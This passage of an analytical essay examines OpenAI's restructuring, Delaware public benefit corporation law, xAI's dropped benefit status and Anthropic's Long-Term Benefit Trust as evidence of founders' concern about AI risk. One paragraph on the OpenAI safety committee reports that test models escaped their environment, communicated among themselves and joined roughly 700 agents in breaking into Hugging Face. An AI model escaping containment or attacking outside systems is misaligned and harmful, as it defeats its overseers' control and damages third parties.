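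The founders had helped create this weakness in 2019, when they gave employees a stake so that OpenAI could compete for talent. People with a stake have a reason to oppose anything that might ruin the company. Employees had been told in the purple boxes that the mission came first. That was perhaps enough to defeat a lawsuit over lost profits, but it could not stop anyone from resigning. Loyalty to Altman and anger at how the board had behaved may have mattered as much as money.

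The directors would have had a better chance of succeeding if they had checked the evidence, lined up a successor and spoken to Microsoft beforehand, but doing so would also have increased the risk that Altman found out and organised against them. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

Altman's fight to return is only weak evidence that he never meant what he said about the board. People who agree in advance to be constrained will probably object when the constraint takes effect, and Altman may have believed the directors were wrong. But his statement in June described a safeguard for the public. He knew by the end of November that this safeguard had not worked against him, and he rejoined the board in March 2024.

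Sutskever took a bigger financial risk than anyone else who voted for the dismissal, since the outside directors held no equity. He testified that he was not worried about losing his shares. But his vote does not show that he was willing to destroy the company to restrain its chief executive, because he had expected a calm reaction and changed sides when the dismissal threatened the company's survival.

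## What did OpenAI give up and keep when it restructured?

Thirteen months after Altman's return, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed it to reconsider, and in May 2025 it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. It still abolished the profit cap, and it completed the recapitalisation that October.

### The first plan and the retreat

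OpenAI (2024) published its first restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. Under the plan, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. As an ordinary minority shareholder, the nonprofit would have lost the power to dismiss a chief executive or stop a product.

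OpenAI explained that it had expected in 2019 to need about $10 billion, that it now needed far more, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people who would finance it, an effect the founders had intended when they designed that structure in 2019. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in April 2025 to invest $40 billion but made part of the money conditional on this restructuring or a similar one.

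Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan because he feared that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would leave the company free to become a "normal company" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives*, 2024). In April 2025, more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, published an open letter asking the two attorneys general to intervene (Goldman, 2025).

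Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings opened a review in October 2024, after news of the planned conversion. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in his state.

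On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and credited conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Jennings's office said more bluntly that the change came after her and Bonta's "engagement and prompting". Bret Taylor, the board's chair, called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. That fairly described who would choose the directors, but the same announcement changed who would get the money by ending the profit cap. Altman wrote that the cap no longer made sense with many companies pursuing AGI.

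OpenAI kept its investors. Within two days, Altman said SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). SoftBank evidently cared more about ordinary shares than about who appointed the board.

### Why the first proposal is better evidence than the final deal

OpenAI's leaders would have had to satisfy two attorneys general whether or not they feared AI. Suppose that 95% of leaders who feared AI, and 90% of those who didn't, would have agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. An observer who was 50% sure that OpenAI's leaders feared AI should then be only 51% sure after learning that they agreed.

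The December plan is more informative because OpenAI wrote it while it still hoped to choose its own structure. Suppose that 30% of leaders who thought outside control was important for safety would have proposed ending it, compared with 80% of those who did not. The proposal should then reduce an observer's confidence from 50% to 27% that OpenAI's leaders valued outside control. These percentages are invented, like the earlier ones, but it is hard to see why leaders who valued the nonprofit's control would have been more likely than others to propose ending it.

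The plan would be weaker evidence if investors had forced it on OpenAI. SoftBank's reaction in May makes this less likely, though OpenAI may not have known in December how little investors would demand. The plan may also have been an opening bid that asked for more than OpenAI expected to get, since Delaware had started its review eleven weeks earlier.

Even at its strongest, the proposal is evidence of how much OpenAI's leaders valued the nonprofit's control, and only indirectly of how much they feared AI. Someone who had watched what happened in November 2023 could fear AI as much as ever and still think that this particular board had made things worse. Altman was also the only founder left on the board that made the proposal, so it is poor evidence of what Sutskever or Brockman wanted.

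OpenAI had a further reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. In February 2025, during an unsolicited takeover bid by Musk, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could help fend him off. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by some of the campaigners behind the open letter, cites this report and notes that such rights commonly entrench founders. Leaders with no interest in safety might therefore have willingly accepted the final arrangement.

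### The terms before and after

The table draws mostly on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three versions.

| Term | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares |
| Profits above the caps | All to the nonprofit | No such claim | No such claim |
| Nonprofit's own stake | About 2%, by a 2023 report | About $30 billion, or 9–19%, by press reports | 26%, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant |
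| Choice of the company's directors | The nonprofit's board ran the business itself | No special right for the nonprofit | The Foundation appoints them all |
| Directors' duty | The mission came before profit | Balance the mission with other interests | The mission alone on safety and security, a balance on everything else |
| Power to stop a dangerous release | The nonprofit's board | The company | A committee of the Foundation's board, as well as the company |
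| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |

Microsoft received roughly 27% of the company, and other investors and current and former employees received the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's *warrant* is a right to buy more shares later at a set price. It pays off if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and the number of extra shares rises with the price. OpenAI has not published the formula.

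The Foundation appoints directors through a special class of stock called Class N. (Anthropic also has a Class N stock, but it carries almost no votes.) Other shareholders cannot appoint directors, but a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation holds 26% of the shares. If every share counts equally, removing a director it supported would take about 90% of the other 74%. If new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake to 15%, about 78% of the rest would be enough. Investors can therefore pressure a director by threatening removal, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

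The Foundation can give up its Class N stock, and with it control of the company, whenever its board chooses. But the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the Foundation to give him at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new company mission or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives him time to go to court. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without his written consent. It has therefore accepted an enforcer it did not choose and cannot replace, something its founders never arranged.

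OpenAI also agreed to publish its Charter. But the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that it must be there to be legally binding.

### What the Foundation gained and lost in money

OpenAI has never disclosed all the caps, so a comparison of the old and new terms has to assume a total. This one assumes that the caps limit investors and staff to $2 trillion combined, and that the nonprofit owns 2% under the old terms and 26% under the new ones. It also assumes that the company issues no more shares and pays out its whole value at once.

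*OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a funding round that valued the company at $1.25 trillion. At that value, the investors' and employees' 98% is worth $1.225 trillion, which is below the caps, so the nonprofit gets only its own 2%. At $10 trillion, investors and employees get their maximum of $2 trillion and the nonprofit gets the rest.

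| Company value | Nonprofit receives under the old terms | Foundation receives under the new terms, without the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 trillion | $25 billion | $325 billion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

At the higher value, the warrant would have to bring in another $5.4 trillion to make up the difference. The old and new terms pay the same when the company is worth about $2.7 trillion if the caps total $2 trillion, or about $6.8 trillion if they total $5 trillion.

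The planned 20% annual rise in the caps would also have shrunk the nonprofit's old claim. If all the caps had risen at that rate, $2 trillion in caps would have become $12.4 trillion after ten years. The nonprofit would then have received only its 2% of a $10 trillion company, or $200 billion. On these assumptions, the old terms were better for the nonprofit at $10 trillion only if OpenAI reached that value within about seven years.

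The nonprofit therefore gave up most in the case where AGI arrives soon and makes one company extremely rich. The founders designed the cap for that case, and Altman still thinks AGI will probably arrive soon. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes a recent interview in which he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. By that forecast, the nonprofit's claim on excess profits had substantial value. Removing it mainly benefited shareholders whose returns would otherwise have been capped.

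OpenAI replies that the new structure funds the mission better. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that it gives the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The timing is a good argument, because a nonprofit that gets its money only after AGI arrives cannot pay for preparations beforehand, and the old nonprofit had given away little. Even Not For Private Gain counts getting the money earlier as a benefit.

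But the Foundation has been slow to spend. It hired its first full-time staff in March 2026 and planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about half a percent of a stake then worth close to $200 billion. A private foundation would have to spend about 5%, or $10 billion. The funding argument also does not explain why OpenAI first wanted to end the nonprofit's control, since a nonprofit can both own valuable shares and appoint the directors. The Foundation also gains from fast growth through its stake and its warrant, which could make its directors less willing to delay a profitable model.

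### Who can stop a dangerous release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. According to Stokel-Walker, Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision.

Under the California memorandum, the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over its actions on safety and security. When the company's own directors decide such matters, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI has not published the contract or defined which decisions count as safety and security, so it is unclear whether a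 deal with the Pentagon, for example, would need the committee's approval.

The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the company's. The chair can attend all the company's board and committee meetings and must receive everything its directors regularly receive, as well as any extra information they get about safety and security. The old board lacked information, and these rights should help with that problem. Zico Kolter is the first chair under these rules.

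Part of the committee's power was OpenAI's own idea. The memorandum refers to authority that the nonprofit's board granted on 15 September 2024, more than three weeks before Delaware opened its review. It states that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases. That power is therefore better evidence of what the directors wanted than the rule on the chair, which first appears among the conditions. But the December plan did not explain what would happen to the committee once the nonprofit lost control.

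Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for models to be delayed twice, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He recalled no resistance. This is some evidence against the claim of the critic Robert Weissman, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee may have met no resistance because OpenAI respects it, or because it has not yet asked for anything that would cost the company a lot of money.

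A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents joined the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that they were its own. A power to halt releases could not have prevented this, because OpenAI was still testing the models. The committee also oversees how the company develops models, so it could have demanded tighter controls if it had known about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI staff had noticed agents communicating with one another in May, but no public record shows that anyone told the committee. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that they had dedicated staff.

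### The same people on both boards

At the recapitalisation, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors was therefore largely a power those seven held over themselves. They owed one set of duties to the mission and another that included shareholders, and the attorneys general required them to attend annual training on the difference. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

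In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a big enough customer for OpenAI to profile on its website. Executives like these know what businesses need from AI, but they also have something to lose if the Foundation delays a model.

The attorneys general had required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. In September, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Until 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem.

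Christiano's appointment fits Delaware's condition, which requires at least two Foundation directors who do not serve on the company's board. California's memorandum is narrower, requiring at least one "current" Foundation director besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it, so on a strict reading, someone who was already a director then would also have to leave the company's board.

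The attorneys general required the seat, but OpenAI chose Christiano to fill it. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports his warnings that AI could soon cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Leaders who only wanted to satisfy regulators could have found somebody less likely to object in public, so the choice is better evidence than the seat itself that OpenAI's leaders take the danger seriously. It is not strong evidence, because OpenAI badly needed to reassure people after the Hugging Face attack, and Christiano has only one vote.

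### The lawsuit and the stock market listing

In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's claims that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Jurors found that he had brought both claims too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Fortune (2026) reported a three-year time limit. Musk sued in 2024, so the finding implies that he knew, or should have known, of his grounds for suing by 2021.

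Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported. The verdict removed a threat to the new structure, but it should not change anyone's opinion of the founders' sincerity. The attorneys general's approval doesn't settle whether the founders were sincere either, since the review covered the transaction's terms and not the motives behind it.

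OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. In September 2026, Altman ruled out listing them that year because of safety concerns, calling it "an ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said OpenAI had put up with its "incredibly complicated structure" so that it could make decisions against its shareholders' interests at such a time. Less than two years earlier, OpenAI had proposed removing the part of that structure that best protects such decisions.

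Delaying the listing could be a sacrifice for safety, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, so leaders with no fear of AI might well have done the same. Ma notes that the company was already leaning towards a delay in June, when a top consideration was the listing of Musk's SpaceX, whose shares jumped and then quickly fell. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it had expected.

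A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create or issue other shares that can vote on the election of directors, with an exception for acquisitions. New shares would still reduce the Foundation's 26% stake, and most of the directors who would have to approve any change in the Foundation's rights also sit on the company's board.

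## How much does public benefit corporation status bind a company?

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law, so their directors have a legal duty to consider more than profit. Almost nobody can enforce that duty. Delaware created the form in 2013, and until July 2026 no judge there had ruled directly on what PBC status requires of directors.

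### What the statute requires

The rules are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, which has eight short sections. A company that wants the status must say so in its *certificate of incorporation*, the document that creates it and sets its basic rules, and must name at least one specific public benefit there. Almost any good purpose qualifies, because the definition covers positive effects, or a reduction of negative ones, on any group of people or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Publishing poetry would qualify, as does Anthropic's purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

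Directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects and the stated public benefit, but the statute doesn't rank or weight the three. If delaying an AI model for six months would cost $3 billion and make a serious accident somewhat less likely, a board could plausibly say that it had balanced these interests whether it delayed the model or released it.

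The statute also protects directors who have made such a choice. They satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to people merely because those people would gain from the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by a dangerous model might sue the company under other laws, but could not sue its directors for failing to balance these interests.

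Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in these decisions, so a director with $1 billion of shares can usually vote to release a profitable model and still count as disinterested. Delaware further protects directors by letting companies excuse them from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. Failing to balance the required interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director has a conflict or the company's certificate of incorporation says otherwise.

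A Delaware public benefit corporation must send its stockholders a statement about its progress at least every two years. The board sets the objectives, picks the standards, supplies the facts and assesses the results. An AI company could measure itself by the number of safety papers it publishes, and report success while its models became more dangerous. The company doesn't have to make the statement public. Outside evaluation is also optional, as Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) explains.

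Founders who want a stricter duty can write one into the certificate of incorporation. They can require public statements and outside certification, or specify that directors who fail to balance competing interests breach their duty of loyalty. Adopting these terms would be better evidence of sincerity than public benefit corporation status alone, because they expose directors to criticism and lawsuits that the standard terms avoid.

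### Entering and leaving the form

In July 2020, Delaware made it easier for a company to become a PBC or stop being one. Until then, either change required approval from holders of two-thirds of the outstanding shares. The amendments lowered this to a majority for both, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). They also abolished the special *appraisal rights* that let stockholders who objected to becoming part of a PBC demand the fair value of their shares in cash. A legal briefing on JD Supra suggests that the risk of these payments had deterred some companies from converting.

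A company can now drop its public purpose with 60% of the votes, which would not have been enough in 2019. A founder with 51% can approve the change alone, but the board must propose it first. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general votes, so unless its certificate of incorporation sets a higher threshold, the main obstacle to giving up public benefit status would be the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the directors.

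### Who can sue

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a private company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Stockholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary Delaware company need no minimum holding, as Open Casebook points out, so the threshold makes PBC directors harder to sue.

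Two million dollars is 2% of $100 million, so the dollar threshold is lower for any listed company worth more than $100 million. For Anthropic, it is much lower than the percentage threshold. PitchBook (2026) reports Anthropic's private valuation as $965 billion, and Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports its value as $1.5 trillion when trading began. The table also includes OpenAI at its reported private valuation, and assumes that all shares in a company are worth the same.

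| Company | Value | Value of 2% | Smallest holding that can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic before listing | $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic at listing | $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | $2 million |
| OpenAI, still private | $1.25 trillion | $25 billion | $25 billion |

Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At that price, plaintiffs need about 20,600 shares to sue, whereas before the listing they needed a stake worth nearly 10,000 times as much. At OpenAI, 2,500 employees with $10 million of shares each would have to sue together. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation could each sue alone, but the Foundation already appoints the directors.

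Listing therefore gives many more investors the right to sue, but they may not use it to promote safety. A fund that thinks Anthropic delays too many products has the same right as one that thinks the company is reckless. Concerned outsiders generally cannot buy shares after a bad decision and then sue over it on the company's behalf, because Delaware generally requires plaintiffs in such suits to have owned shares when the directors acted. A charity could buy $2 million of stock in advance, but it would be suing as an investor, and listing gives the public no new right to sue.

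The legal writer Apostolos Latsonas argues in *The Punctilio of Humanity* (2026) that Delaware's attorney general could also, in principle, sue if OpenAI abandoned its duty to humanity. But the PBC subchapter gives the attorney general no specific power to enforce the balancing requirement. The office had influence over OpenAI's restructuring because a nonprofit controlled the company. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so the same argument would be harder to make there.

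### The first court decision

The first case about PBC directors' duties involved MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In January 2025, it urgently needed cash to meet the terms of its debts. Two of its lenders offered $20 million, along with an option to turn about $109 million of existing debt into shares. They would pay $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the company's 2021 funding round, and their combined stake would rise from about 25% to nearly 85%.

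Three independent directors reviewed the offer, hired advisers and looked for alternatives. Holders of more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote. The chief executive and a company lawyer had also recommended a vote, but the directors approved the deal without one. Stockholders who owned nearly 30% of the company sued.

At an ordinary Delaware company, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, held that PBC directors have no such duty, because aiming only to maximise the price would conflict with the three-way balance they must strike. The judge left open whether courts should still review whether the directors' balancing was reasonable. He dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs had not alleged facts that would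 defeat the statute's protection.

The plaintiffs' complaint that the directors did not search hard enough for a better deal concerned only the stockholders' money. Cook reasoned that directors must inform themselves about all three interests, so plaintiffs who accuse them of being uninformed must address all three. If later courts read this strictly, a stockholder who showed that an AI company's board had ignored a model's dangers might still lose because the board had studied the company's finances carefully. Stockholders would find it no easier to prove that no sensible person could approve the decision. Cook likened that test to the one for corporate waste, which requires showing that a company received essentially nothing for what it gave up.

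The ruling is a limited precedent. Glover and Korn (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*, caution that the complaint was thin, that the plaintiffs had not first used their right to inspect company records, and that a higher court may disagree. But Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, note that there was no direct case law on PBCs before this ruling. The only ruling on the directors' duty in the form's first thirteen years therefore favored the directors, in a case brought by investors who wanted a better deal.

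### How xAI dropped its public purpose

Elon Musk's xAI was founded in March 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to create a "material positive impact on society and the environment". As written, Nevada's law was stricter than Delaware's. The Decoder reported that Nevada required a yearly outside assessment and a published report on the company's impact.

Nevada records show that xAI had removed the public benefit language by 9 May 2024, according to Sacra's *xAI Ends Public Benefit Status*. The status had lasted about fourteen months. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its mission. The change became widely known only in 2025, when CNBC reported on filings that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had found. A Dailymotion summary of that report adds that xAI never published an impact report, and that Musk's lawyer was still calling the company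 a benefit corporation in court papers in May 2025.

The filing was public, but hardly anyone seems to have noticed it for about a year. xAI apparently broke its reporting duty without consequence and then gave up its public benefit status. Musk had warned about AI for years before he founded the company, so the episode is poor evidence that he feared AI less in 2024 than in 2023. It more strongly suggests that a founder who controls a company can easily adopt and abandon the status.

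### What the form lets directors do

Critics can argue that public benefit corporation (PBC) status lacks most of what a company needs to bind itself. The duty has no clear trigger, the people who can enforce it usually want profits, the board writes its own progress report, and a majority vote can end the arrangement. Greg Curtis runs the Holdfast Collective, the nonprofit that holds shares in the clothing company Patagonia, itself a PBC. He told Latsonas that the form can slip into "greenwashing completely" because it lets companies look virtuous while they carry on as usual.

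Public benefit corporation status can even help a company move towards profit. Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, argues that Delaware designed the status for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, whereas OpenAI used it to make profit a legitimate aim for an organisation that had put its mission first. The law's protection for directors who sacrifice profit then also covers those who depart from the mission. This criticism is weaker for safety decisions, where OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, and it doesn't apply in the same way to Anthropic, because it did not start as a nonprofit.

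Other groups may push a company towards profit even if its directors are free to resist stockholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, stresses the power of "superstakeholders", such as employees and technology suppliers with large stakes in future profits. A broader legal duty would not have protected OpenAI's board from this pressure in 2023.

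Defenders of public benefit corporation status have a good argument when a buyer offers a high price. The same chapter describes a problem that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales identified. Suppose an investor with 100 shares would give up $50,000 to keep a company responsible, and a reckless bidder offers $20 a share above the market price. Selling earns the investor an extra $2,000. If those shares have a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing to sell is worth only $5 to the investor, so the investor sells. If thousands of shareholders reason this way, the takeover can succeed even though nearly all of them dislike it.

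Directors who can refuse the offer may spare investors that result. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. He says Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. PBC directors could have weighed their other concerns against the price, and Cook's ruling makes that argument much safer.

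Public benefit corporation (PBC) status also lets directors give their real reasons for a decision. An ordinary board can delay a dangerous model if it argues that an accident would hurt the company's long-term value. It is in a weaker position if it admits that the delay will lose stockholders $3 billion with no return. A PBC board can admit this and say that the public's safety was worth the money. This freedom matters most when a model endangers outsiders but not the company's profits.

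Even so, the takeover protection adds little at the two AI companies, because Anthropic's founders can already outvote a hostile buyer and the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Public benefit status also adds little to a board's freedom in everyday decisions, since courts already give the boards of ordinary companies wide discretion.

PBC status protects a board that forgoes the $3 billion, but it also protects one that takes the money, as long as its members are informed and have no conflict of interest. It therefore permits restraint but does little to require it. OpenAI and Anthropic were both PBCs in February 2026, when Anthropic resisted the US Department of Defense's demands and OpenAI, by Goldblatt's account, did not visibly do so. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of the companies' leaders. Two companies are a small sample, and they differed in other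 ways, but PBC status was evidently compatible with either choice.

### What choosing the form says about a founder

Companies with no connection to catastrophic AI risk also choose PBC status. ABC News lists three publicly traded examples: the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems. Veeva went public as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, so a company can adopt the form even after it has public stockholders. All three are far smaller than Anthropic, and none has faced a choice like whether to withhold a model worth billions.

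Public benefit corporation status has few drawbacks for founders and can bring them goodwill and more freedom from stockholders, so even a founder who isn't worried about AI risk has reasons to choose it.

Suppose that 60% of AI founders who fear a catastrophe would choose public benefit corporation status, as would 50% of founders who don't. An observer who was 50% sure that a founder was worried should then move to about 55% on learning that the founder chose it. These percentages are guesses, but a much wider gap between them would be hard to defend. The status should add even less evidence if the observer has already taken into account a stronger limit on the same company, such as Anthropic's trust.

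## What does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust bind, and who can overrule it?

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors put safety ahead of profit, but stockholders can still elect, remove and sue them. The founders did not think this status was enough, so in 2023 the company gave the outside trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose a growing share of the board. The trustees now control four of the seven seats, but they do not run the company. The founders and employees, acting together, can overrule them.

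### The 2023 design

Anthropic planned for outside oversight in its first year, when it wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for a 2021 funding round. The committee would not elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, lawyers looked for ways around the design, and the committee became a trust.

The early date makes the plan better evidence of what the founders believed. In 2021 ChatGPT did not exist and Anthropic had nothing to sell, so the founders could expect little credit from customers or officials. But they could expect the plan to help recruit safety researchers, and promising to share power two years later required them to give up little at the time.

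Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a *purpose trust*, which Delaware allows to serve an aim rather than particular people. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for people who can sue if the trustees neglect their interests. The Trust's aim matches the company's own, so its trustees must see that Anthropic balances profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, so it has no beneficiaries who could sue to enforce it. Three of the lawyers who designed it, John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that Anthropic can enforce it, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. They mentioned no such right for the public. This leaves enforcement to the company and stockholders the trustees are supposed to restrain.

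The trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which at first gave the trustees one of five board seats. Their share would rise to two seats and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised them a majority within four years regardless. It argued that a gradual start would let it correct mistakes in an experimental structure, and that young companies work best when they have few people to consult.

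The trust has five seats for trustees, who serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. They included Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees choose their own successors, but must first consider the views of Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent.

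The trustees also have rights to information, which OpenAI's board badly lacked in 2023. They can request whatever is reasonably appropriate to their purpose, although Anthropic may refuse to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable effort. Anthropic must also give them advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of most of the company's shares. Notice doesn't let the trustees veto an action, but it gives them time to act through the directors they chose. An ordinary product launch may not count as a transfer, in which case the trustees would need to know enough to ask about it.

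The design also included a *failsafe* that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic argued that new arrangements like this are seldom right at the first attempt, and said the required majority would rise as its technology became more powerful. That is a reasonable argument for having an override, but the stockholders who could use this one might profit from ending the trust.

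### How slowly the trust filled its seats

The trust appointed Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, to Anthropic's board on 29 May 2024, according to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI. The site dates the trust's right to choose a majority of the board to November 2024. The trust's appointees did not become a majority until 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

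Anthropic had promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board by September 2027. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, asked whether it did and answered "Kinda." Anthropic met the deadline almost a year and a half early, but the trustees had left part of their power unused for a similar length of time.

The majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. According to loops, the board still had three directors from the trust: Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell. The other three were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could decide most evenly split votes for more than four months.

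The trust still had the power to fill the fourth seat. The trustees may have been right to search carefully, since a poor director could do lasting harm. But leaving that deciding seat empty loosened the limit on the founders as surely as an amendment would have.

### The dispute over the failsafe

AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, made the best-known early criticism of the trust. It noted that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms Anthropic had not published, and argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could act against stockholders' wishes.

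Some of the terms later became known from Anthropic's charter. The Longterm Wiki gives the required majority as 75% of the voting power until November 2025 and 85% after that. The count excluded the trust's own stock and non-voting preferred stock. The only other route relied on majorities among the founders and the holders of preferred stock.

The higher threshold made the trust easier to protect. If stockholders loyal to it held 20% of the votes, the other 80% could have outvoted them under the 75% rule but not under the 85% rule.

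This answers only part of the criticism. The 85% is a share of votes, not people, so a few large investors might have supplied most of it. An investor could also have tried to buy enough shares to reach the threshold, abolish the trust and resell at a higher price. The alternative route may have been easier.

Anthropic defended the trust by saying that it had balanced durability with flexibility, and that it was not yet ready to recommend the trust as an example to others. Outsiders could not judge that balance without seeing the trust agreement. In October 2026 loops was still asking Anthropic to publish it, along with a separate voting agreement that might oblige the trust to choose directors in certain ways.

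### What changed at the listing

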